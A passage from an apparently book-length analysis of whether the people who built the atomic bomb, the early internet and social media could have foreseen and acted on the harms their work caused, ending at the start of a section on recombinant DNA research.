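Some people did warn of the danger in time, but the warnings before 1939 were based on limited understanding. Soddy and Wells foresaw the weapon without knowing how it could work, and Szilard had the right idea about neutrons but the wrong elements. It is reasonable to say that nobody could have foreseen fission itself, which mostly excuses Rutherford. That excuse does not apply after January 1939, when the basic facts were public and physicists drew the right conclusion from them within days.

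The warnings also reached the decision-makers. Joliot, Fermi and Pegram heard Szilard's case and answered it. Fermi briefed the American navy in March 1939, and that October President Roosevelt received a warning letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein. The organisational failures came later and were fairly ordinary. The best example is from 1941, when the British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to America. Wellerstein says that the chairman of the American uranium committee didn't share the report, and that the programme sped up only after a British visitor came to find out what had happened.

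Inability to act explains a lot about what physicists did in 1939, but not everything. They probably couldn't have prevented the bomb, because laboratories in at least five countries had the equipment or the knowledge to continue, and with Hitler in power none of them could safely stop alone. But physicists could have delayed the spread of particular results, as the carbon measurement shows. The plan of March 1939 failed even though most of the necessary people had already agreed to it, and a clear cable from Fermi or Bohr in February might have persuaded the French.

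The bomb was roughly what the better forecasts had described. Frisch and Peierls were conservative about its power, and foresaw that the best defence would be a threat to retaliate with the same weapon. Einstein's letter wrongly suggested that it might have to be carried by boat. The biggest mistake was about who would build it. Nearly everyone who pressed for secrecy or speed in 1939 and 1940 feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to making one.

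The remaining explanation is narrowed attention, which could apply to the bomb itself or to its consequences. There is little sign that the technical appeal of the work kept physicists from foreseeing the bomb in 1939. If anything limited their thinking, it was doubt that a bomb would work, which Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all shared. That doubt was a fair reason not to break with custom, but a poor reason to say so little about the consequences.

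## Internet security: whether early designers could have acted

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network the US Defense Department launched in 1969 to connect computers at universities and research firms. In 1983 its engineers switched it to TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that the internet still uses. The milestone was a working network, and the immediate consequence was that strangers could use it to break into the connected computers.

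The common account is that the designers trusted one another and so gave no thought to attack. Vint Cerf, who devised TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, told the Washington Post something similar in 2015. He said that the designers had not focused on how someone might wreck the network on purpose, and that getting it to work at all was hard enough. David Crocker, who helped develop email, told the same newspaper that nobody still knew how to solve these security problems, so it was silly to think that people could have solved them thirty or forty years earlier.

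Crocker has a point about some of the problems, since nobody knows how to write a large program without flaws. But others were easy to address. For example, anyone could have warned users not to choose their own first names as passwords, and somebody gave that warning in 1973.

### Break-ins in 1973

Bob Metcalfe, in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973), warned the other ARPANET sites that their computers were easy to break into. His one-page memo was number 602 in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series in which the network's engineers publish proposals and standards. He wrote that many people used their first names, their initials or a row of neighbouring keys such as ZXCVBNM as passwords. Some sites had machines that let people dial into the network without identifying themselves, and the telephone numbers had spread like those "scribbled hastily on the walls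 of phone booths". In the weeks before the memo, someone had crashed at least two major computers under suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password for a third.

The memo is hard to reconcile with the view that the early network could rely on trust among its users. David Rosenthal, a software engineer who worked through the period, defends the designers in *Nobody cared about security* (2018), but even he says that security mattered little in the early days because everyone involved knew everyone else. David Walden, who helped build the network's first routers, recalled that anyone who misbehaved would have lost his job. By 1973 this was no longer true, because the people breaking in included schoolchildren.

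According to Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, computer scientists at a seminar in Colorado in January 1972 also debated whether messages should carry some proof of who sent them. Peter Denning, who ran computers that strangers could try to log in to, wanted a kind of caller ID. He recalls that most of the others there opposed it because they thought people had a right to be anonymous. This looks like an example of Merton's "basic values", since the majority heard the security argument but cared more about anonymity.

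Denning believes caller ID would have stopped many later attacks. It might have stopped some, but intruders often work through a computer they have already taken over, and caller ID would then identify that computer's innocent owner. In the 1990s, for example, a British teenager broke into an American air force laboratory through telephone lines around the world.

Some of the engineers also thought they were building a prototype. Alex McKenzie, another member of the team that built the routers, told Xconomy that they assumed another network would come along and "learn from our mistakes". That was a reasonable excuse for leaving things out in 1969, but it became weaker each year as the prototype kept growing and no replacement appeared.

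### Encryption for the military only

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The idea of a national computer network included encryption from the start. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022) describes a 1964 plan by Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, in which every message would be encrypted all the way from sender to recipient. He wanted to encrypt even trivial messages so that a spy could not pick out the valuable ones by looking for encryption. The civilians who built the ARPANET left encryption out because it added complexity and they didn't need it.

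The military did need network security. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that work on an encrypted system for defence and intelligence users began in 1973, and that the system was running by 1976. Devices at the edge of the ARPANET encrypted secret messages before they crossed the civilian network. In 1983 the military moved its computers to a separate network, partly because it saw the growing ARPANET as a security risk.

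So one part of the Defense Department was paying for a network without encryption while another part encrypted its traffic over the same lines. Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, argues that the missing security was "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise", because the department had separated research on networks from research on securing them. This is another case of compartmentalisation, although here it kept a solution, rather than a warning, from spreading.

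Shackelford reports in *5 milestones that created the internet* that Cerf and Kahn suggested building encryption into the internet's core rules, and that the intelligence agencies objected without publicly saying why. The objection is public only because Cerf hinted at it in a 1983 paper, so we know little about how firm it was. In an interview reported in The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*, Cerf also gave a more ordinary reason for leaving encryption out. He said he had been working on the network for five years and wanted to get it built and tested.

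It isn't clear that the military's method would have worked for everyone anyway. In traditional encryption, both sides need the same secret key. If every pair of computers has its own key, a network of *n* computers needs

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys.

The ARPANET had 37 sites in 1973. If each had one computer and every pair of computers needed its own key, the network would have required 666 keys. A million computers would need about 500 billion. The military avoided this by having a central authority hand out keys, but the internet has no authority that everyone trusts. Researchers published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line in 1976, when Cerf and Kahn were already well into their design. Shackelford adds that the computers of the time may have been too slow to encrypt everything, and a slow network might have attracted few users.

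### Leaving security to the connected computers

The designers followed what engineers now call the *end-to-end principle*. The network only carries packets of data, and the computers at either end do everything else, such as checking that a file has arrived intact.

Suppose the network checks a file at every step and delivers it intact, but a faulty disk then damages it. The receiving computer has to check the file itself to ensure it is correct, so most of the network's checks were unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to encryption. The military's devices encrypted messages at the edge of the network, which left them readable between the device and the computer. Only encryption on the computers themselves could protect messages all the way from sender to receiver.

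Rosenthal argues that this made security easier to add, because people could improve one service without rebuilding the network. His example is spam. Commercial junk email arrived in 1994, and by the following April a draft standard described how a mail server could check who was sending a message. The draft came quickly, but a standard doesn't ensure that everyone will use it.

Cerf has said much the same about the original plan, telling eWeek that the computers "had to defend themselves" and check who was contacting them. The trouble is that this asks every site to be careful. Suppose each of the 37 sites has a 90% chance of having no guessable passwords, and the sites are independent. The chance that all of them are safe is

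0.9³⁷ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

An intruder who gets into one badly run site can use it to attack others, so the site's owner doesn't suffer all the resulting harm. The end-to-end principle gives good reasons for putting security on the connected computers, but it doesn't create an incentive for their owners to pay for it.

Some early designers secured their systems without being told to. Peter Kirstein, who connected Britain to the ARPANET in 1973, had much the same technology as everyone else but more to lose. Rosenthal quotes him as saying he worried that people would accuse him of allowing improper use of British and American computers, so he put a password on his gateway. He believed it was the first password on the network, and he recalled no security breach over that link in the 15 years he ran it.

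### Encryption as a munition

American arms export rules had long treated encryption as a munition, but *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, explains that hardly anyone noticed before the 1970s because few people outside government used encryption. When programmers wanted to add it to ordinary software, they needed a licence to send that software abroad and had to negotiate each case with the State Department. Rosenthal considers these restrictions the main reason the early internet lacked security. The ARPANET had reached Norway and Britain by 1973, so a network with encryption built in would have had to stay inside the United States.

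The clearest effects came in the 1980s. The distributors of Unix, an operating system popular in universities, removed encryption from the versions they exported, along with the hooks that would have let others plug it in. Jim Gettys ran into the same problem with the X Window System, which lets a program on one computer display its windows on another. He and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to include Kerberos, MIT's system for proving a user's identity over a network. The university's lawyers advised that even calling someone else's encryption software would bring X under the export controls. The programmers could only leave room for others to add encryption later.

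A deal in 1992 made it easier to export encryption with 40-bit keys, and exported web browsers used this weaker encryption. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and a hundred such computers need about three hours. American customers could have browsers with 128-bit keys, which would take the same hundred computers far longer than the age of the universe to try. Companies therefore had to build, test and distribute two versions of their products, and many smaller companies left encryption out.

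Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. In 1993 a grand jury began investigating him for possible export violations, which carried up to a million dollars in fines and several years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, and the government relaxed the export rules over the next few years. Rosenthal and Gettys both reject the idea that the Internet's designers lacked imagination. Rosenthal writes that developers did care about security but also "cared about staying out of jail". Gettys writes in *Mythology about security* (2018) that export controls "crippled Internet security" from the beginning.

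The export-law defence is strong for the late 1980s and early 1990s, but "from the very beginning" dates it too early. Export law had nothing to do with the 1972 vote against caller ID, and there is little sign that it worried anyone designing the ARPANET then.

Rosenthal also goes too far in saying that the law made comprehensive security impossible. People disagreed at the time about what the law covered. Ball (1988) relayed the programmer John Gilmore's argument that the controls didn't apply to publicly available software. MIT produced an exportable version of Kerberos with the encryption removed, and Schwartz (1994) pointed out in *CERT, about NFS* that someone overseas could write the missing part. *Kerberos availability* (Scanlon, 1995) quotes a message from Roger Bolton in Australia, who reported that people had already rebuilt a working version and that it was available on sites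 in Norway. The makers of OpenBSD, a version of Unix, did all their encryption work in Canada, so they were importing it into the United States instead of exporting it.

These workarounds took time and money, and an unpaid programmer would have needed courage to risk prison by relying on Gilmore's argument. So the law probably delayed encryption by years, even though determined people could get around it.

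### What export law does not explain

Rejecting weak passwords such as ZXCVBNM did not require an export licence. Export law also does not explain careless programming, which affected even the software that Rosenthal and Gettys have in mind.

*Murphy's law and computer security* describes a mistake in version 4 of Kerberos, which made its secret keys from guessable values such as the time of day and the number of the running program. An intruder who worked these out could make the same keys and impersonate other users without knowing their passwords. Legal limits on encryption don't explain the mistake, because this was the full Kerberos with its encryption intact. The source code contained a better way to make keys, but the programmers didn't use it until version 5. The X Window System had a similar flaw on some systems, where the secret code that protected a user's screen had only 256 possible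 values.

The network's standards are better evidence of what the designers were thinking about, because the designers had to write them down. Lougheed and Rekhter (June 1990) published a version of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the separate networks that make up the internet use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The security section of this 29-page document consists of one sentence: "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

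The new version did also enlarge part of each message so that it could carry proof of who sent it. But sixteen years later, Murphy (2006) found in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis* that a later version still had no internal protection against forged or altered routes. A network could announce itself as the route to someone else's addresses, and its neighbours would generally accept the announcement. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube at home made such an announcement by mistake and cut the site off for much of the world.

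Veterans of the early internet discussed the sentence on a history mailing list in May 2026. Carpenter (2026), in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, called it an "infamous phrase" that authors used liberally for years. He traced it to March 1992, but the BGP document had used it nearly two years earlier. He wrote that security sections had become normal by about 1989 but that most stayed very weak for a long time. Steve Crocker, David's brother, recalled suggesting that every standard be required to include a security section. He had just taken charge of security at the internet's standards body, and he confirmed that this was in October 1989.

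If Crocker remembers correctly, the sentence let authors satisfy his rule without looking for security problems. Radiologists in the earlier experiment found the breast mass when it was on their list, but they had to tick a box for it, whereas authors could write that they hadn't looked.

Other people had considered security. John Day wrote that a rival international effort to design network standards began work on security in about 1982 and left a place in its design for checking identity when one program connects to another. Carpenter remembered simple attacks on the computers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, from about 1986.

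In the discussion, Bill Ricker recalled working in computer security at MITRE, a non-profit company that advised the American military. MITRE's security experts helped write the government's standards for secure computers. They repeatedly told the company's computing staff to protect the machines that outsiders could reach by telephone, but got no response. One Monday they found that the staff had introduced a set of new security measures over the weekend, without explanation. The experts learned why only when the astronomer Cliff Stoll published a book about chasing a group of German hackers, who had been dialling into MITRE and using its computers to reach other sites.

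All of this was recalled about forty years later, so it warrants some caution. When Barbara Denny posted a link to a 1995 newspaper article quoting Cerf, he replied that he did not remember saying it.

### The worm and the hearing

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet and slowed many of them until they were useless.

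The worm broke into computers in several ways. Sendmail, the standard email program, had a testing command that let outsiders send it instructions to run. Another program reserved space for a 512-character request but never checked the length. The worm sent 536 characters, and the extra ones overwrote part of the computer's memory and made it run the worm's code. The worm also guessed passwords, starting with users' names and their account names spelled backwards. Metcalfe had warned about this kind of password fifteen years earlier. Encrypting the traffic between computers would not have prevented any of these attacks.

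People responded quickly to the worm. Denny notes that the government's research agency had a centre set up that same month to coordinate responses to such attacks, and Greg Skinner thinks the worm made the people who wrote standards much more aware of security. Crocker's appointment came within a year. But the BGP document came out nineteen months after the worm and contained a single sentence on security, so Murphy is a little generous in writing that BGP dates from before the internet "became perilous".

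A Senate committee heard a more public warning on 19 May 1998. Seven members of L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, testified that they could make the internet unusable for the whole country in less than 30 minutes. Timberg (2015) reports that the method they had in mind relied on flaws in BGP. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, replied, "We're going to have to do something about it."

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who had worked on security since the 1960s, testified the same morning. *Weak Computer Security in Government* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1998), the transcript of the hearing, records him saying that the fundamental problem was "a real lack of foresight". His evidence was Multics, an operating system that he and others began designing in 1965. They made it secure from the start and made sure it would cope with the year 2000, although they didn't expect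 anyone to be using it by then.

Multics does show that designers could plan for security in the 1960s. But a lack of foresight is an odd explanation for 1998, since Neumann had already given the Senate similar warnings in 1996 and government auditors were about to report significant weaknesses in all 24 of the largest federal agencies. Neumann offered a better explanation, that security was not part of the business model of the companies that made most personal computers. The committee's summary also quotes him as saying that few people would admit the need for drastic action "until high-visibility disasters occur".

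The year-2000 problem is a useful comparison. Many programs stored years as two digits and might fail when 99 became 00. Government Executive's *Y2K focus overshadows big security issues* (1998) reported that witnesses at the hearing complained that the problem was drawing attention away from security. Governments and companies spent huge sums to fix it in time. They knew exactly when the failure would come and that their own computers were at risk. Security had no deadline, and much of the harm would fall on others. The aviation agency, for instance, told its auditors that it had seen nothing worse than "common vandalism".

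Microsoft's incentives were similar. In May 1995 its head, Bill Gates, told his executives that their security plans needed strengthening, but also that every product should "go overboard on Internet features". A former manager told Timberg that people whose features missed the release didn't get stock.

One result was that Windows split a 14-character password into two halves of seven when storing it, so an attacker could guess each half separately. There are 26¹⁴ possible passwords of 14 letters, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, using a 26-letter alphabet. Guessing the two halves separately takes at most 2 × 26⁷ attempts, or about 16 billion, which is about four billion times fewer.

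Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority in January 2002, after a series of worms had spread through its products and major customers had threatened to leave. Improving security still took years because customers wanted new versions to work with old ones, so old flaws stayed in use long after Microsoft had fixed them, much as Collingridge would have predicted. The National Security Archive (2019) reviewed the L0pht hearing two decades later and found that the government had written many new security standards but that its agencies were still struggling to follow them.

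### Who could have acted

Metcalfe described break-ins, weak passwords and open telephone lines more than nine years before the switch to TCP/IP, while the design could still be changed. He didn't foresee organised crime or spying on today's scale, but people could have chosen better passwords without foreseeing either.

The statements also reached the people who decided, unlike in the cases of radiation and the atomic bomb. Metcalfe wrote directly to the network's working group, and the engineers in Colorado argued about caller ID before rejecting it. Cerf and Kahn, who wanted encryption, were themselves the designers. The military's work on encryption stayed separate, but that was a decision about who could use it.

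The internet's early designers mostly could not have acted on encryption. The intelligence agencies objected in the 1970s, computers were slow, and export law was an obstacle from the 1980s until about 2000. This is good evidence that people can foresee a consequence without being able to prevent it. Passwords, unguarded telephone lines and the worst programming mistakes could have been dealt with, but often not by the network's designers, who couldn't choose passwords for every user or correct the code at every company. They did write the standards, though, and could have addressed security in them.

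The break-ins happened much as Metcalfe described. The most dramatic forecast, that someone would shut down the whole internet in 30 minutes, has not come true. L0pht was right that BGP was weak, but seems to have overestimated how soon anyone would want to exploit it that way, since criminals and spies generally need the internet to work.

Narrowed attention explains part of this, and Cerf's own statement is the best evidence for it. It explains less of what happened later, because by the 1990s software companies had heard the warnings many times and had the money and skill to respond. Microsoft did respond once its customers threatened to leave.

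## Social media: what its builders knew, and when

By the 1990s, engineers had been warning software companies about security for years. The people who built social media heard far fewer warnings at first, and some of the most important evidence later came from their own companies.

The milestone here is a service that lets an ordinary person reach a huge audience. The immediate consequences are organised harassment, false stories that spread quickly, and children who find it hard to stop using the service. The history has two periods, which support different explanations. In the first, engineers built features such as Twitter's retweet button with little thought of misuse. In the second, Facebook's owner, Meta, had its own evidence of harm to teenagers and had to decide how to respond.

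### The retweet button

Twitter (now X) lets people publish short posts, called tweets, to anyone who follows them. At first, users had to copy someone else's tweet into a new post and add "RT" and the author's name to pass it on. In 2009 Twitter's chief executive, Evan Williams, brought in the developer Chris Wetherell to lead the team building a button for this. Wetherell had built Google Reader, a program for following websites, and had studied how information spreads online.

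Ten years later he told BuzzFeed News that he had hoped the button would help people from underrepresented communities be heard. The team talked about earthquakes and other emergencies, where fast sharing would plainly be useful. The question of what people would actually share came up only two or three times. Technology companies often turned something users already did by hand into a feature, and at the time they gave this little thought.

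This looks a lot like the case of the radiologists who searched for nodules and missed a breast mass. The team wanted to make sharing easier, and it could design and release a button for that without knowing what people would share. More expertise probably wouldn't have helped, since Wetherell was already an expert on how information spreads.

The BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'* reports Wetherell as saying that nobody at Twitter anticipated how the retweet button would change the service. That is slightly too strong, because somebody did ask the right question, though nobody pursued it. Wetherell is speaking from memory, but he is fairly believable on this point because hindsight bias usually makes people remember more foresight than they had, and he remembers having very little.

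### Why a button made such a difference

Copying a tweet by hand takes only a few seconds, so it isn't obvious why saving the effort should matter. One reason is that copying made people look at what they were about to share. David Rand, who studies misinformation at MIT, told BuzzFeed News that there was some evidence that more reflective people are better at spotting false stories. (He was comparing different people, so this doesn't prove that slowing someone down would improve that person's judgement.)

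The other reason is arithmetic, and it is the same as for a nuclear chain reaction, except that *k* is now the average number of further copies that each copy of a tweet leads to. If *k* is below 1, the total number of copies, including the original, is

1/(1 − *k*).

Suppose that when people share by hand, *k* is 0.3 for a dull tweet and 0.6 for an outrageous one, and that the button makes people 1.8 times as likely to share anything. These numbers are invented for illustration.

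| | *k* by hand | Total copies | *k* with the button | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dull tweet** | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| **Outrageous tweet** | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.08 | Keeps growing until it runs out of new readers |

The button increases both rates by the same factor, yet the dull tweet still gains less than one copy while the outrageous one spreads widely. A feature can therefore fill a service with outrage without favouring outrage in particular. An earthquake warning would also spread widely, so the team was right about emergencies. Anyone who understood why the warning would spread had most of what they needed to predict that outrage would too, but they had to ask what else people would be as keen to share.

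### Gamergate

In 2014 Wetherell's saved Twitter search for "journalism" began to fill with the phrase "ethics in game journalism", a slogan of Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. He noticed that its participants used retweets to coordinate their attacks and could spread a false picture of someone faster than the person could respond. "We didn't build a defense for that," he told BuzzFeed News. He recalled watching the first Twitter mob use the button and thinking that his team might have "handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon".

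The technologist Andy Baio analysed 316,669 Gamergate tweets sent over 72 hours and found that 217,384 of them, about 69%, were retweets. BuzzFeed News takes this as evidence that the retweet button propelled the campaign. It may have, but the percentage needs a comparison. If 69% of tweets about football were also retweets, the figure would not be evidence of anything particular to harassment. It also doesn't measure how many participants would have copied the tweets by hand without the button. Wetherell's observations of how people used the button are probably better evidence than the count.

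Wetherell took his concerns to a small circle of engineers who worked in social media. One of them answered, "This is not something we need to think about." The remark is evidence of a rather complacent attitude among engineers, but it can't be treated as Twitter's decision, because Wetherell doesn't say that the engineer had any power over the button.

Facebook had copied the retweet button by then. The 2012 presidential election was a big moment for Twitter but a disappointing one for Facebook, which introduced a share button on phones eight days later. It also put more links in its *news feed*, the stream of posts each user sees. Josh Miller, a former product manager at Facebook, recalled that Twitter was at its peak and that Facebook wanted news and public debate too. Facebook could have studied three years of retweeting first, but it seems to have been interested mainly in Twitter's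 popularity.

In 2019, insiders still disagreed about what had caused the trouble. Jason Goldman, who was Twitter's head of product when Wetherell's team built the button, thought the biggest problem was the quote retweet, which lets people add a comment. He said people use it to mock each other. Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, suggested that adding a comment might make people think before they share. Two people with this much experience had watched the same feature for years and drawn opposite conclusions, so it would be unfair to expect the team to have predicted the details in 2009.

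It is much fairer to expect the builders to have foreseen the general kind of harm. Junk email had been a nuisance since the 1990s, so engineers had had more than a decade to see what people do when sending a message to a crowd costs almost nothing.

### Who could have changed the button

No known warning from 2009 describes what Twitter's retweet button would do. "What is getting shared?" was a good question, but it didn't predict anything, so Twitter's managers had no warning to ignore and there is no forecast to check against what happened later.

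They could have acted if they had thought of it. In 2019 WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, stopped people from forwarding a message to more than five others at a time. WhatsApp said the limit significantly reduced forwarding, although it may not have reduced the number of false messages forwarded. Rand suggested that a service could stop people from sharing articles they hadn't opened. Twitter could have tried either idea when the button was new.

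By 2019 the retweet button had become harder to change. Advertisers relied on users to spread their posts for free, and Wetherell thought they would be less interested in a service without the button. Even he opposed removing it, because he thought people would then pay users with large audiences to spread their messages, giving those users too much power. He preferred to suspend retweeting for groups of users who regularly spread awful posts. This fits the Collingridge dilemma fairly closely, except that the early ignorance was partly voluntary.

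Narrowed attention therefore best explains the first period. The builders have some excuse because the harm depended on what millions of users chose to do, but they had barely tried to imagine that harm.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, especially girls. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) recounts that the report led a group of American states to investigate. Lawyers have since shown juries more of the company's internal documents.

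*Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes one document recommending that, to "win big with teens", the company should "bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. Instagram's rules require users to be at least 13.

These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that some were below its minimum age. They are weaker evidence that Meta knew it was hurting them, since a child might keep coming back to an app because it is fun. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to show and would naturally pick the most damaging ones, so the exhibits have the same selection problem as old warnings.

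Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave more direct evidence in August 2026, when several states took the company to trial in Oakland, California. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta's internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company admitted in public. He also testified that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Béjar was testifying for the states, and Meta denied their allegations. The two sides settled in the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict. If he is right, the warnings reached Meta's chief executive, whereas Stafford Warren's advice about radiation got no further than General Groves.

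If people weren't having a good experience, Zuckerberg asked the jury in an earlier trial, "why would they keep using the product?" This reasoning works for most products. People who dislike a restaurant, for example, don't go back. But it fails if people use the product compulsively, because then they return even though it makes them unhappy. A company that measures only how often people return can't tell satisfied users from compulsive ones. Relying on that measure alone would be a case of narrowed attention, and Béjar said Meta's designers focused on how often and how long people used its products. But Meta had also studied harmful experiences, so it had another measure it could have used.

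### The verdicts of March 2026

The first of these lawsuits to reach a verdict in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (reports differ), and used to run to the school bathroom to check how many people had liked her posts. She developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

American law generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided this protection by suing over design features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and filters that make faces look prettier. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of anything Kaley had seen. The case therefore has no direct bearing on harassment or false stories, although the legal protection is one reason people outside the companies have borne so much of the harm these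 cause.

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury decided against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, list the main findings:

- Both companies were negligent in how they designed or ran their services.
- Their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley.
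- They knew that their services were dangerous, or likely to be, when children used them.
- They failed to give adequate warning.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70% of it. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but the verdict required only nine votes.

Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from her difficult home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google argued that YouTube is more like television than social media. Its data suggested that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an endless feed. Both companies also pointed to the safety settings they offer. These points are reasonable. The one about YouTube Shorts seems particularly strong, but it addresses only one of the features her lawyers complained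 about.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its services were. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded both the sexual messages they received and Meta's response. Much of the argument about mental health doesn't apply to this evidence, because no study is needed to show that adults should not send children such messages.

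### Appeals, settlements and later rulings

Meta's share of the Los Angeles award is $4.2 million. The company earned that much in revenue about every eleven minutes in 2025, when its revenue was $201 billion. But around 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, and if each cost Meta the same amount, the total would be $8.4 billion.

The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that the companies had some strong grounds for appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July and YouTube about a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*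 (2026).

Other cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his lawsuit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). At the end of October, Meta settled with another teenager during the trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

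The states have won much larger sums. In August a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, which will help to fund state programmes, according to Moon (2026), *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its revenue, over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

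In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading Facebook users over privacy, misinformation and hate speech. A jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The total could have reached about $219 billion, but the judge set the penalty at roughly $570 per violation.

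### How much harm a verdict can establish

The companies insisted throughout the Los Angeles trial that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. The verdict doesn't refute this, because the jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's troubles. Jurors could find that it was and still believe her home life mattered more. There is also no agreed definition of social media addiction.

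We also can't learn from the trials how common such harm is. Courts chose Kaley's case and several others as tests for the rest, but defendants can settle the cases they expect to lose and plaintiffs can drop weak ones, so the cases that reach a verdict may be quite unlike those that don't. Everyone who sues believes that social media harmed them, so the courts hear very little from teenagers who used Instagram and were fine.

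A service can seriously harm some people while having hardly any effect on the average user. Suppose that Instagram makes 5% of its teenage users worse off by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ from one another) and has no effect on the others. The average effect is then

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, an experiment would need about 25,000 teenagers in each of two groups. A smaller experiment would usually miss it, even though 50,000 of every million users would be noticeably worse off. So "no effect on average" and "serious harm to some" can both be true, and each side can cite the claim that supports its case. Comparing heavy users with light users is easier than running such an experiment, but teenagers may spend more time on their phones because they are unhappy.

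Meta's internal studies have a different limitation. They recorded harmful experiences, according to Béjar, but these don't always lead to lasting illness. Still, the company didn't need proof of illness before telling parents what it had found. A water company that finds lead in its pipes should likewise tell its customers before anyone has measured the effect on their children.

### What Meta could have done

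People were warning about social media well before 2021. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, published a book about the dangers of Facebook in 2012. He was an outsider, so his book doesn't prove that Meta knew. The internal studies are much better evidence, and the jury in Los Angeles concluded that the company did.

The August settlement also indicates what Meta could have done. The company agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. It will hide the number of likes on minors' posts, stop minors from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm. California's attorney general said Meta would make the changes within months, so technical difficulty can't have been much of an obstacle.

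Some of the weaker measures Meta had already tried seem to have done little. The states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly praising "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app, when very few of them used it. People who have trouble closing an app are unlikely to turn on a reminder to do so. The new limits apply by default, which should help, although children can still register with a false date of birth.

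Meta's best defence is that it couldn't do much alone. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the settlement's success depends on other services, including TikTok and YouTube, following Meta's lead. If Instagram closes at midnight and TikTok doesn't, some teenagers will move to TikTok, and Meta will have lost users without helping them. Physicists had a similar problem in 1939, when no laboratory wanted to withhold its results while another published.

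This defence may explain why Meta kept the endless feed, but it doesn't explain why the company would understate the results of its own studies. Meta could have told parents the truth even if TikTok didn't. It would have lost some users by doing so, and Béjar testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety.

If his account is accurate, the second period is mainly a case of an organisation discounting a warning because doing so was profitable. Better imagination would not have helped much, since the company already had the information. The settlement addresses this problem more directly than the time limits do, by requiring an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general. If it works, the next bad results should reach someone who doesn't lose money by acting on them.

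## Recombinant DNA: a field that paused to consider the dangers

Studying only failures cannot show what causes them. The retweet team and the scientists at Los Alamos were absorbed in a goal, but so, presumably, were people in many fields where nothing went wrong. It helps to ask what was different about a field where researchers did think ahead. The best-known example is molecular biology in the 1970s, when researchers stopped some of their own experiments because they thought them dangerous.

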